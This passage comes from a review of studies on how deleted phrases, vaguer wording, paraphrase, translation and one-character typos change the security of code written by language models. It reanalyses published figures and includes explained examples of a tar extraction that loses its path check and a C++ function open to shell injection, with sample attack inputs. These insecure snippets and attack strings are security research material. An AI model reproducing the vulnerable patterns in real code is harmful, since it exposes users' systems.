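The risk ratios rose from about 1.3 for the second sentence to about 2.2 for the sixth. In Java, the risk was in the opening sentence, with risk ratios of 1.61 for Qwen, 1.69 for Athene and 2.31 for Phi-4. Cicalese and colleagues suggest that the opening defines the task and the later sentences set its limits, and they relate this to how models attend to different parts of a text.

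The size of the deletion mattered least. Removing a whole clause was significantly associated with vulnerable code only for Qwen in Python, with a risk ratio of 1.32 in a group of about 72 variants. For Athene in Java, the significant association was with the smallest deletions, with a risk ratio of 1.42.

The researchers also examined up to 546 combinations of phrase type, position and size. They highlight three kinds of deletion: a wh-phrase (WHNP or WHADVP, such as "which" or "how") from the opening sentence, a noun or prepositional phrase from a late sentence, and a short subordinate clause (SBAR) or verb phrase from anywhere. For the opening-sentence pattern in Python, the vulnerability rate was 7 to 39 percentage points above the average for all variants. However, the researchers focused on combinations with above-average rates, and among hundreds of combinations, many of them rare,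 some will be well above average by chance.

### The average deletion changed little

If ordinary phrases often protected the code, removing them should have made the variants clearly more vulnerable than the originals. The table gives the vulnerability rates for the originals and then the variants.

| Language | Qwen | Phi-4 | Athene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 40.66% → 45.46% | 38.00% → 45.16% | 37.33% → 39.10% |
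| Java | 10.07% → 10.14% | 9.17% → 8.44% | 5.51% → 9.62% |
| C | 1.35% → 0.33% | 0.68% → 0.49% | 1.36% → 0.49% |

The paper's counts show that the Python variants are more vulnerable than the originals for all three models, although its text describes them as less vulnerable. The increase ranges from about 2 to 7 percentage points. The largest relative increase, for Athene in Java, starts from only seven vulnerable originals.

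Even the Python increase may not be caused by deletion. Each original prompt counts once in the originals' average, but a prompt with many phrases contributes many variants to the variants' average. If prompts with more phrases also describe riskier tasks, the variants will have a higher rate even if the deletions change nothing. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that most deletions were neutral for security and that only particular kinds raised the risk.

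### The task may explain the dangerous groups

The evidence for those kinds has the same problem. Cicalese and colleagues compared each group with all the other variants, which come mostly from other prompts, rather than comparing each variant with its own original. A group can therefore have a high rate either because its deletions did harm or because its tasks were risky from the start.

Deletions in later sentences show how this could happen. Few prompts have six or more sentences. *Is Your AI-Generated Code Really Safe?* (2024) lists the prompts' average length as 55.01, compared with 67.85 for HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. One prompt yields about 29 variants on average, so the 22 variants with a deletion in the sixth sentence may come from two or three tasks. If a model always writes vulnerable code for those tasks, 100% of the group's code will be vulnerable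 whatever the researchers delete.

Long prompts probably describe riskier tasks. The six-sentence redirect example is a web application. According to *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which used the same dataset, 67 of the 150 tasks do not involve web development. Many of those 67 involve memory management or arithmetic, where typical mistakes in C have no direct equivalent in Python, so most of the weaknesses CodeQL found in Python must have come from the other 83 tasks.

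If the third and fourth sentences occur mainly in web tasks, the deletions in them may have had no effect. Qwen wrote 61 vulnerable Python programs from the original prompts. If all of them came from the 83 web tasks, its rate of vulnerable programs for web tasks with nothing deleted was 73%. The same rough calculation gives 69% for Phi-4 and 67% for Athene. These rates are close to those after deletions in the third and fourth sentences, which were 70% and 75% for Qwen, 72% and 71% for Phi-4, and 69% and 67% for Athene.

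The WHADVP result looks much weaker when compared with the estimated rates for web tasks. At those rates, 27 variants would produce about 20 vulnerable programs from Qwen, 19 from Phi-4 and 18 from Athene. The actual numbers were 23, 21 and 19. The excess could easily be due to chance, but the estimate assumes that every vulnerable original, and every prompt that lost a "when" or "how", was a web task. If some were not, the deletions might have had a real effect.

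### A setting that CodeQL always flags

Web tasks in Python also carry a risk that depends little on the details of the prompt. Flask, the library in the invoice example, has a debug mode that helps programmers find errors. An attacker who reaches the debugger may be able to run arbitrary code, according to GitHub's *Flask app is run in debug mode*. CodeQL checks for this setting, and Cicalese and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL reported at least one problem.

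Models often switch on debug mode. Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 of the same prompts to seven AI tools and asked for Python. CodeQL reported 559 weaknesses, of which 381 exposed sensitive information. Debug mode accounted for 69% of those 381, or nearly half of all the weaknesses reported. Amazon's CodeWhisperer never switched it on, even though it received the same prompts, so the choice seems to depend heavily on the model.

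Security-related wording in a prompt can influence whether a model turns on debug mode. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, the static analyser Bandit reported 54 cases of the weakness that covers debug mode in code GPT-4 wrote from plain prompts. Asking the model to prevent the top weaknesses in the CWE catalogue reduced the number to 22. The prompts that Cicalese and colleagues shortened contain no such request, and there is no obvious reason why deleting "when" from a description of an image upload would make a model turn on the debugger.

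Some tasks also lead to insecure code under almost any wording. One prompt in the dataset asks for a program that inserts a username into a system command. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all wrote code with weaknesses for tasks of this kind under nearly every prompt template, including those that explicitly asked for security. When asked for a simple login page, the models kept writing the password into the code or running Flask in debug mode. Any variant of these prompts would probably count as vulnerable, so the vulnerability would be wrongly attributed to whichever phrase was deleted.

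### Why Java shows the opposite pattern

The variants in all three languages have the same deletions in the same positions. If later sentences generally contained the constraints that keep code safe, deleting them should make Java code less safe too. Another possible explanation is how the researchers handled programs that CodeQL could not analyse.

CodeQL analysed every Python variant but only 87% of the Java variants, because many Java programs did not build. The study seems to have counted these failures as safe, since the Java rates fit a total that includes them. For example, Qwen's rate when the prompt lost a WHNP, 14.29%, is 13 out of all 91 variants, although about 9% of Qwen's Java programs failed the analysis.

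Long prompts tend to ask for larger programs with more libraries, and these programs are more likely to fail to build. This would make deletions in later sentences look safer than they were, and deletions in the opening sentence look riskier by comparison. Phi-4 had both the highest build failure rate, 18%, and the highest risk ratio for the opening sentence.

For Athene, about 5.7% of the variants with later deletions counted as vulnerable, compared with 9.7% of those with deletions in the opening sentence. If all 533 of Athene's failures were in the later group, excluding them would raise that group's rate to 9.8%, and the difference would disappear. The failures probably weren't all in that group, so they may explain only part of the Java result.

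The position measure also looks unreliable. By subtraction, about 3,000 of the 4,320 variants have their deletion in the opening sentence, or about 20 per prompt, compared with fewer than four per prompt in the second sentence. But the prompts printed in the papers all have at least two sentences, and their opening sentences are not several times longer than the rest. The parser may have joined several sentences into one.

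### Deletions that seemed to make code safer

Cicalese and colleagues set aside every significant result with a risk ratio below 1 because those deletions had not increased the risk. Their discussion therefore omits the deletions associated with fewer vulnerable programs. In Python, roughly 36% of Qwen's programs were vulnerable after a deletion in the opening sentence, compared with about 67% after a deletion anywhere later and 41% when the prompt was untouched. At face value, deletions in the opening sentence made the code safer.

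Some deletions may have made the code safer. The original programs were often insecure, and removing an insecure detail from the description lets the model choose something better. Deleting an instruction to run a system command, for example, also removes the opportunity to run it unsafely. But the low rate could equally reflect the tasks, because every prompt has an opening sentence, so this group includes far more of the short, harmless prompts. Reporting the protective results would have helped readers see that the comparison can reflect differences between tasks as well as effects of deletion.

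### A comparison that would settle the question

The published percentages are not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. In Athene's Python code, 19 of the 22 variants with a deletion in the sixth sentence were vulnerable. That would be strong evidence of harm if the programs from the original prompts had all been safe. If those programs were already vulnerable, the deletions did not introduce the vulnerabilities.

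A paired comparison would show which is true. It would match each variant with its original and count how often the code went from safe to vulnerable and how often it went from vulnerable to safe. If the deletions had no effect, the two counts should be about equal. If losing a "when" or a late sentence did harm, changes towards vulnerable code should clearly outnumber changes towards safe code.

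A model's output can vary from run to run, so a study would need to generate several programs from each prompt. The analysis would also have to treat all variants of one prompt as a cluster, because counting 29 versions of a login page as independent tests makes the results look more certain than they are.

The answer would be more useful if the test also deleted an unimportant phrase of similar length from the same sentence, to separate the effect of losing a constraint from the effect of broken grammar. It would also help to record which weakness appeared. If the prompt lost "only if the file lies inside the folder", a missing path check would be a direct effect, but enabled debug mode would not. The data that Cicalese and colleagues released should allow at least the basic pairing, because every variant has an original from the same model in the same language.

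The researchers also repeated the experiment on 109 originals and 353 variants, generating three programs from each and averaging the results. The same kinds of phrases and the same positions stood out, so chance in a single generation is unlikely to explain the overall patterns. But the repeat used the same analysis, and averaging three attempts does not remove the effect of a task's own risk. The repeat was also too small to check the most striking groups. A random sample of 353 variants would include only about two of the 27 that had lost a wh-adverb phrase (WHADVP).

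### Phrases that state a requirement

The experiment leaves out some of the deletions that matter most in practice. In the invoice prompt, the parser could mark the clause "only if the file lies inside the invoices folder" as an SBAR, and the researchers could then delete it. But the Treebank scheme does not normally treat a single adjective before a noun as a separate phrase. "Signed-in" is part of the noun phrase "a signed-in user", and "their own" is part of "their own invoices". The method would remove the whole noun phrase in each case, so it could not shorten "their own invoices" to "invoices", which is an edit a person might make because the shorter version still reads well.

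The method also produces edits that people would rarely make, such as removing "when" but leaving the rest of the clause. A person shortening the prompt would cut the whole clause and repair the sentence, so the model would receive fluent text with no sign that anything was missing.

Cicalese and colleagues extend their warning to casual rewording, but they only deleted words, so their results are not evidence that a paraphrase with the same meaning makes code less secure. They propose a tool that would warn developers when a prompt lacks the sensitive types of phrase. The tool would need to recognise requirements as well as grammar, because "who has the key" and "who owns the invoice" have the same structure but only one restricts access to data.

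Phrases that name a safeguard provide better evidence that particular words matter. Many of the password-hashing programs that Morkonda and colleagues examined added a salt only if the prompt asked for one. A developer who shortened "hashed with a random salt" to "hashed" could lose the salt, and logging in would still work.

Morkonda and colleagues also tested one direct change of wording. They asked IBM's watsonx for a function that uses the system command `ping` to check whether a web address responds. It wrote seven lines that passed the user's text straight to the system, which would let an attacker add their own commands. When the researchers added a request to "validate and sanitize the input", it returned 36 lines with input checks comparable to those in CodeWhisperer's safer program. This is a single example, but the extra code carried out the added instruction, while none of the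 deletion results can be traced from a particular phrase to a particular safeguard.

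## Is it the rewording or the lost detail that makes code less secure?

Deleting a phrase from a prompt removes information and also changes the wording, and either change might make the code less secure. If only the missing information matters, developers can reword a prompt freely as long as they keep every requirement. Rewording is risky even then if new wording alone can make the code insecure.

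On average, most of the harm comes from missing information. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) varied both wording and detail in one large experiment. Meaning-preserving paraphrases changed the overall vulnerability rate by less than two percentage points, while replacing complete prompts with vague and sometimes contradictory ones raised it from about 20% to 35%. However, an average can stay steady even when many programs become vulnerable, if as many others become safe.

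### An early test on one task

Pearce and colleagues ran a small test of wording as early as 2021, as part of their study of GitHub Copilot. They started with an unfinished Python program containing a comment that asked for a function to remove an email address from all subscriptions in a database, a task that risks SQL injection. They made 16 altered versions, each with a single change, and requested up to 25 suggestions for each. The table shows some of the results.

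| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 |
| "Remove" replaced by "delete" | 9 of 25 |
| "In a secure manner" added | 10 of 25 |
| Comment deleted | 13 of 25 |
| Secure database function added nearby | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added nearby | 17 of 18 |

Rewording the comment turned Copilot's top suggestion, the one it offers by default, from safe to vulnerable. So did replacing "remove" with "delete".

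With 25 suggestions per prompt, the difference between 6 and 10 vulnerable suggestions could easily be chance. Excluding the two versions with an extra database function, 36% of all suggestions were vulnerable, or about 9 in 25. The reworded prompts were therefore typical, and the unchanged prompt may have produced fewer vulnerable suggestions by luck. Adding "in a secure manner" seemed to do as much harm as rewording, which also suggests noise. The extra database functions had by far the clearest effect.

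### Four levels of detail

Wang and colleagues tested many more tasks, 165 in all. They selected 33 specific weaknesses from eight broad categories in the CWE catalogue and designed five tasks for each weakness. Each task is to write a single Python function. They then wrote prompts for each task at four levels of detail, modelling each level on an imagined author.

| Level | Imagined author | Content of the prompt |
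|---|---|---|
| L0 | Expert engineer | A precise description with enough detail to make the task unambiguous |
| L1 | Intermediate developer | Clear aims and main steps, but only a sketch of some unusual cases |
| L2 | Junior programmer | The aim and a rough structure, without data types, input validation or error handling |
| L3 | Beginner | General business needs without technical detail, sometimes with contradictions |

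The prompts are about the same length at every level. None contains a security instruction or tells the model how to implement the task. For instance, a prompt might ask for bold text, but it would not name the HTML tag to use.

The following pair is constructed to show the two extremes. At L0, a prompt might read:

> Write a Python function that renames a document in a shared workspace. It receives the user, the document and the new title. The document's owner and its listed editors can rename it. Return True after a change, and False if the title is empty or the user has no such role.

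At L3, it might read:

> Write a Python function for our shared workspace, where the whole team keeps its documents. People often need to rename things, so it should be quick and easy for everybody. At the same time, titles that colleagues already rely on should stay the way they are and never suddenly change.

Each prompt is about fifty words long. The L3 version leaves out the owner and the editors, so the model has to fill in who may rename a document. It also requires both easy renaming and titles that never change, which no program can fully provide.

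### Two paraphrases of every prompt

Wang and colleagues also prepared two paraphrases of each of the 660 original prompts, bringing the total to 1,980. One paraphrase uses synonyms and different sentence structures, and the other reorders the requirements and adds linking phrases. A language model helped write them, and experts checked that each kept the original's meaning and level of detail.

Ten models wrote the code, ranging from small open models such as CodeQwen1.5-7B to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4. All date from 2025 or earlier. An automated reviewer checked each program against a checklist that experts had written for the relevant weakness. It counted the program as vulnerable if it found a defect with confidence above 0.9.

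This method reviews the code without attacking the running program, so the rates depend on the reviewer's judgement. In a later check, three language models voted on each program, and the vulnerability rate still rose as the prompts became vaguer. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Grok-3, were also among the models being tested.

### The two effects side by side

The paper gives a rate for each of the eight categories. Weighting these rates by the number of tasks in each category gives the following averages for all 165 tasks.

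| Level | Original wording | Synonyms and new sentence structure | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 20.1% | 20.7% | 20.8% |
| L1 | 23.0% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| L2 | 24.5% | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| L3 | 35.3% | 34.6% | 34.9% |

Within each row, the wording changes the rate by at most 1.8 points. From L0 to L3, the rate rises by 14 to 15 points in every column.

The contrast is sharpest for access control (CWE-284). At L0, the vulnerability rate was between 12.39% and 13.70% for all three wordings. With the original wording, it rose from 13.59% at L0 to 49.84% at L3. The rate for handling errors and unusual conditions (CWE-703) rose from 23.12% to 58.59%.

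| Category | L0, range across three wordings | L0 to L3, original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (CWE-284) | 12.39–13.70% | 13.59% → 49.84% |
| Exception handling (CWE-703) | 20.87–23.12% | 23.12% → 58.59% |
| Control flow (CWE-691) | 14.84–17.17% | 14.84% → 36.41% |
| Handling of resources (CWE-664) | 18.38–23.65% | 18.38% → 34.62% |
| Comparison (CWE-697) | 11.25–12.46% | 11.25% → 18.12% |
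| Protection mechanisms (CWE-693) | 31.30–32.17% | 31.87% → 38.00% |
| Calculation (CWE-682) | 3.48–4.93% | 4.79% → 4.38% |
| Neutralising input (CWE-707) | 31.25–32.70% | 31.25% → 30.75% |

Paraphrasing at L0 had its largest effect on resource handling, where synonyms and new sentence structures raised the rate from 18.38% to 23.65%. One difference of about five points is not surprising among so many comparisons, and at L1 the same kind of paraphrase lowered this category's rate by three points.

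Small differences between the originals and the paraphrases may also come from different mixes of models in the runs. The published percentages are consistent with 32 programs per task for the original prompts and 23 for each paraphrase, and neither number divides evenly among ten models. Comparing the two kinds of paraphrase with each other avoids this problem. Their overall rates were almost identical at L0 and never more than 1.4 points apart.

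Correctness tests also suggest that losing a requirement does more harm than changing the wording. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) gave ten models programming problems that had a requirement removed, vaguer wording, or added typing and formatting errors. On the short problems of HumanEval, removing one requirement lowered the share of solved tasks by 11.8 percentage points on average. Using vaguer words while keeping every explicit requirement lowered it by 7.1 points.

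Part of the larger drop is automatic, because the tests still check the requirement that the prompt no longer states. The vaguer prompts also gave functions and variables less informative names, so they weren't pure paraphrases. When Akli and colleagues reworded the description but kept the function's name, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 95.7% originally. Its score fell to 89.0% only with the full rewording.

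Missing requirements and vaguer words did much less harm on LiveCodeBench, a collection of longer contest problems. Removing a requirement lowered the score by 0.9 points on average, and vaguer words lowered it by 0.2. These problems often repeat information across the description, stated limits and worked examples, so a model can recover a missing detail from another part of the prompt.

### Weaknesses that hardly respond to detail

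Calculation errors were rare at every level. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simple enough for the models to handle safely without a detailed prompt. Python may also help, because its integers cannot overflow.

For protection mechanisms, such as cryptography and credential handling, nearly a third of the programs were vulnerable even with complete prompts (L0), and the rate rose by only about six percentage points by L3. The researchers' explanation is that safe code in this category depends on recalling the right library or a standard pattern. A vague prompt interferes little with that recall, and a detailed one apparently doesn't help much either.

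The rate for neutralising input, the category that covers injection attacks, did not rise steadily. It was 31.25% at L0, 32.62% at L1, 27.12% at L2 and 30.75% at L3. Wang and colleagues propose that the most direct solution to these tasks, such as joining the user's text to a database query, is insecure, and that clear instructions lead the model to it.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The researchers say here that clear prompts push models towards the simplest solution, though elsewhere they say that vague prompts do. Without a test, such a flexible idea can fit almost any result. The dip at L2 was also only about half as large with the paraphrased prompts, so some of it may be chance.

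Akli and colleagues give better evidence that a detail can mislead a model. In one contest problem on finding the shortest route between cities, the prompt limits the length of each road. The model chose a method that works only for some road networks, but it wrote a correct solution when the limit was deleted. These are errors of correctness, but a detail in a prompt could lead a model to an insecure design in the same way.

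Much of the difference between categories may come from which safeguards a task description usually includes. A complete description often says who may do what and what should happen after an error, and these ordinary requirements are also security constraints. It rarely says how to separate a user's text from a database command or which password hash to use. Losing detail can therefore remove an access rule, but it rarely removes an instruction about hashing because the prompt seldom had one.

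Wang and colleagues say they excluded even implicit security instructions, such as prescribed hashes and input-cleaning routines. But an access-control task is hard to describe completely without saying who has access. If their L0 prompts include this information, the rise in CWE-284 shows the effect of losing phrases that set constraints, such as "their own" in the invoice prompt.

### How far the result applies

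Because the researchers kept the prompts at a similar length, the experiment measures the effect of lost content rather than brevity. A short prompt that keeps every requirement may still produce secure code. The L3 prompts replace the technical detail in L0 with general remarks, which may themselves distract the model.

The levels also differ in several ways at once. About 70% of the overall increase comes in the last step, from L2 to L3, which removes the remaining technical structure and also introduces contradictions. For exception handling, the L2 prompts already omit error handling, yet the rate was only 32.66% at L2, compared with 58.59% at L3.

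Contradictions in a prompt can reduce the correctness of code more than missing details do. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) tested the two separately. The small model CodeLlama-7B solved 31.9% of programming tasks with the original descriptions, 19.6% with incomplete ones and 13.6% with contradictory ones. If security suffers similarly, the results at L3 overstate the effect of missing detail alone.

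The shortened invoice prompt is closer to L2, because it is clear and consistent but incomplete. For access control, the vulnerability rate roughly doubled from 13.59% at L0 to 27.81% at L2. The L2 rate is probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary deletion than the L3 rate of nearly 50%. But the L2 prompts lack many details, so their rate does not show the effect of removing one phrase.

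The scoring is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues say they excluded programs that did not do the task. The models failed more often with vaguer prompts, so fewer programs should have remained at L3. But the published percentages fit the same number of programs at every level. Either the tables include the failed programs, or the researchers replaced them. A separate check of only working programs from GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B also found more vulnerabilities at L3.

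The vulnerability rate rose as detail decreased for all ten models, including the more capable ones. At L3, the larger open models tended to write more vulnerable code than the smaller ones, although these models differ in much more than size. Step-by-step reasoning and self-review reduced many of the rates.

### A steady average can hide unstable programs

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks, and 14 of the programs are vulnerable. Someone paraphrases every prompt, and again 14 programs are vulnerable. The vulnerability rate is 14% both times, but the results for individual tasks could look like this:

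| | Safe after paraphrase | Vulnerable after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe before** | 76 | 10 |
| **Vulnerable before** | 10 | 4 |

Ten programs became vulnerable and ten became safe, so the average stayed at 14%. It would also have stayed at 14% if the same 14 tasks had produced vulnerable code both times, so the average doesn't show whether individual programs changed. A company comparing models may care only about the average, but a developer who rewords one prompt needs to know whether that particular program will stay safe.

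Wang and colleagues report averages for whole categories, so their results cannot distinguish between these two cases.

Akli and colleagues counted the problems whose results changed with the wording, though they measured correctness rather than security. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini (which one of their tables labels GPT-4o-mini) solved 52.5% of the problems with both the original wording and a vaguer one. With the vaguer wording, 62 problems went from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong, together about 12% of the 1,055 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the researchers ran on their own machines, 45 problems went from wrong to right and 48 from right to wrong.

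Translation is another way to reword a prompt without changing its requirements. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) translated 460 Python and Java tasks from English into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, and native speakers corrected the translations. Three models attempted every task ten times in each language.

No prompt language was best on every set of tasks. All three models solved more of the Python tasks with Chinese prompts, but this advantage did not appear in a second set of larger Python tasks. Claude 3.5 passed the tests in 37.13% of its attempts at the Java tasks when prompted in English, but only 17.91% when prompted in Hindi.

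Individual results also changed in some cases where the average barely moved. GPT-4o mini passed the tests in 23.35% of its Python attempts with English prompts and 23.91% with Italian ones. The published effect size implies that about 54% of the changed results were improvements and 46% were losses. With that split, a rise of only 0.56 points means that roughly 7% of all results changed.

One published example shows how this happens. The task was to return all subclasses of a given class. When prompted in Chinese, the model collected them in a set, which removes duplicates automatically. When prompted in English, it used a list, which kept the duplicates, so the code failed the tests. A similar design change could add or remove a safeguard.

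*Code Roulette* (2025) also found that lightly paraphrasing the prompt made the generated programs noticeably different from the originals, and that heavier paraphrasing added only a little to the difference. The comparison measured only similarity, so the new programs may have been just as secure.

The kinds of weakness can also change while the average stays almost the same. When Urmi and colleagues added security guidance and a warning about malicious users, the share of GPT-4o's programs with a weakness fell only slightly. But code injection (CWE-94) dropped from 10.1% to 4.1% of the reported weaknesses, while command injection rose from 43.9% to 49.7%.

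### When the change is not caused by the wording

A model's output varies from run to run, so a program that is vulnerable after a paraphrase might have been vulnerable without it. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) therefore tests three solutions per task to see whether the vulnerabilities recur. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found that a one-character change can turn secure output into vulnerable output, but isolated examples still need careful interpretation because of run-to-run variation.

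The scoring method can also make results appear to change with the wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring rules that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. They tested seven models with 12 wordings of the instructions on six sets of questions, most of them about science, mathematics or general knowledge.

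On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring already recognised equivalent answers, accuracy varied little under either method.

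Hua and colleagues show that scoring can exaggerate the effect of rewording on average scores. But individual answers also change in their data. In a sample checked by hand, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 wordings and incorrectly under others. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain this. A single rewording would change fewer verdicts, because the 27% includes every question where even one of the 12 wordings led to a different verdict.

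In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model's output score into the contributions of different combinations of input words, and measured how these contributions changed after small edits to the prompt. Among 50 open models, larger models and those with additional training on example answers were less sensitive. This method can detect effects of wording that comparing final answers would miss, but a shift in the score does not always change the answer.

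Security scoring has a problem similar to the one Hua and colleagues describe. Given a paraphrased prompt, a model might replace a standard path check with an equally good one of its own. If the static analyser does not recognise the new check, it will report a vulnerability that does not exist. Attacking the programs from both prompts with the same inputs would help to show whether the paraphrase had changed the code's security.

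## Can a typing error remove a safeguard?

It can. Changing one character in a prompt led the model DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check that kept an archive from overwriting other files on the computer. Sternfeld and colleagues found this example by making about two thousand small random changes to each prompt and testing the resulting programs for function and security. Most changes made no difference, and the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary typing error does harm.

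### Typing errors and working code

Earlier experiments with small prompt changes checked only whether the code still worked. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied more than 30 kinds of change that should keep the meaning, including keyboard slips, swapped letters, synonyms and renamed functions. They made five versions of each prompt for every kind of change, and gave a model credit for a problem only if it solved all the versions.

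This standard is strict because a model had to solve 50 altered versions of each problem, covering ten kinds of change to the written description. The largest CodeGen model, from 2022, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems with the original prompts but 12.8% under this standard. The measured harm also grew as the researchers added versions, because each one gave the model another chance to fail.

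The effect looks much milder on average. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed practitioners about 25 kinds of prompt change, kept the 18 that most respondents considered realistic, and tested each kind separately on six open models. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered the average pass rate from 31.8% to 30.1% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 45.7% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

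Individual programs could still change in important ways. One task was to count the distinct characters in a text, regardless of case. When a typing error repeated the word "it" in the prompt, the model StarCoder wrote a program that now counted capital and small letters separately, even though the prompt still said to ignore case.

The average effect is also small in more recent models. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, report how typing and formatting errors affected the ten models that they also tested with missing requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of HumanEval problems with or without the errors, while GPT-5-mini dropped from 96.3% to 93.3%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, the model in the archive example, rose from 72.0% to 73.8%. Deleting one requirement instead lowered its score to 61.6%.

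Automatic correction of typing errors can also remove a safeguard. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, train code models on prompts with errors, and have the model first correct each prompt to get a better training target. They discard a correction if it changes the prompt's length by more than half, partly because a model can delete constraints while correcting errors. That limit would miss serious losses, since removing "only if the file lies inside the invoices folder" shortens the invoice prompt by only about a third.

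### Testing function and security together

To measure security as well, Sternfeld and colleagues needed tasks with tests for both properties. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides 119 such tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The function must do something risky, such as open a file or use an address supplied by a user, but the description deliberately contains no hint about security.

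Every generated program goes through two sets of tests. The functional tests compare its results with the expected ones. The security tests run it on an attack and check, for example, whether the attack altered a database, kept the program running past a time limit or made it read memory outside the permitted area.

Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions to every task. One passes all the tests, and another works but fails a security test. Together they show that code for the task can work and still be insecure, and that a programmer can avoid this without losing any functionality.

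Paired tests can therefore distinguish a typing error that breaks the program from one that silently removes a safeguard.

### Eighteen changes to every token

Sternfeld and colleagues used 108 of the tasks, between 19 and 25 in each language. They altered one token of the prompt at a time, in three ways:

- They replaced one character with a random letter.
- They replaced three characters of the token with random letters.
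- They replaced the whole token with one of the ten tokens whose internal representation in the model is most similar.

Six versions of each kind make 18 mutations per token. The prompts averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the language and the model, so a typical prompt had about 1,800 to 2,600 mutations. Across all the tasks and the three main models, there were roughly 700,000 altered prompts.

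The main models were CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B), all open models specialised in code. The number gives the size of the model in billions of parameters, the values that it learns in training. With the unaltered prompts, their secure-and-functional rates were:

| Model | C | C++ | Go | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (70B) | 10.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 26.1% | 40.0% |
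| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 33.3% | 52.4% | 38.6% | 43.5% | 56.0% |

At these rates, mutations could make the code better as well as worse. The rates are low by current standards. When Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval without mutations on newer models, about 66% of the programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro were both secure and functional.

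### The archive example

A tar archive packs many files into one. Each entry's name specifies where its file should go during extraction. The task is to write a Python function that extracts an archive into a given folder and returns True on success and False on failure.

From the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program whose main part looks like this, in simplified form:

```python
with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
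    for entry in tar.getmembers():
        if not is_inside(folder, entry.name):
            raise Exception("entry leaves the folder")
    tar.extractall(folder)
```

The loop works out where each file would land. If any file would end up outside the folder, the function stops before it extracts anything.

The mutation turned the comma after "otherwise" into a capital V, so the prompt now contained the word "otherwiseV". From this version, DeepSeek-Coder wrote:

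```python
if not os.path.exists(archive) or not os.path.exists(folder):
    return False
with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
    tar.extractall(folder)
```

The new code no longer has the loop, though it looks careful because it first makes sure that the archive and the folder exist. An ordinary archive still extracts correctly, so a functional test shows no difference.

An attacker could now supply an archive with an entry named `../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` means "go up one folder", so a program that extracts into `/srv/uploads` would write to `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Linux computer. The program needs administrator rights to overwrite that file, but without them the attacker could still replace any file the program is allowed to change, which may include its own code. Python 3.14 and later reject such entries by default, but older versions extract them.

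The mutation removed a check that was already flawed. The original program compares the two paths character by character, so it would accept a file in `/srv/uploads-old` as lying inside `/srv/uploads`. It passed the security test because the test did not include that attack.

In a second example, Qwen3-Coder wrote a C++ function that lists the files in a directory chosen by the user. The original program passed the directory's path to the `ls` command as a separate argument, which the system treats purely as data. After a three-character mutation changed "path" to "LotY" in one place in the prompt, the program instead inserted the user's text into a shell command. A user who entered `tmp && echo hacked!` could make the system run `echo hacked!`.

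Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that this mutation removed the clue that the path is untrusted. That is doubtful, because the altered prompt still calls the directory user-provided in two places.

### How widespread and how strong the effects were

The researchers counted the tasks on which at least ten mutations changed the result, and they calculated what share of the mutations changed it. Ten mutations are only about half a percent of those tried on a typical prompt.

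A large share of the tasks reached that threshold, but the pattern varied by language. In Python, some mutations affected many tasks, but only a small fraction of mutations affected each one. In Go, fewer tasks were affected, but those that were affected were much more sensitive. Python was the most affected language at a threshold of one mutation and the least affected at a threshold of 50.

Changes to security alone, with the function intact, were rarer than changes to whether the program worked.

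Qwen3-Coder was the most stable of the three main models. Replacing a whole token did not have a much larger effect than changing one letter. The researchers repeated the letter changes on two other models, gpt-oss (120B) and Qwen2.5-Coder (3B), and got broadly similar results. The changes tended to affect gpt-oss more, although it is 40 times larger.

Overall, mutations did more harm than good, especially to code from CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. This comparison needs care because the researchers calculated harm only for tasks where the original program passed, and improvement only for tasks where it failed. Suppose 20 of 100 original programs pass, and mutations spoil 12% of these and repair 3% of the other 80. On average, they spoil 2.4 programs and repair 2.4, so the overall pass rate stays the same even though a passing program is four times as likely to be spoiled as a failing one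 is to be repaired.

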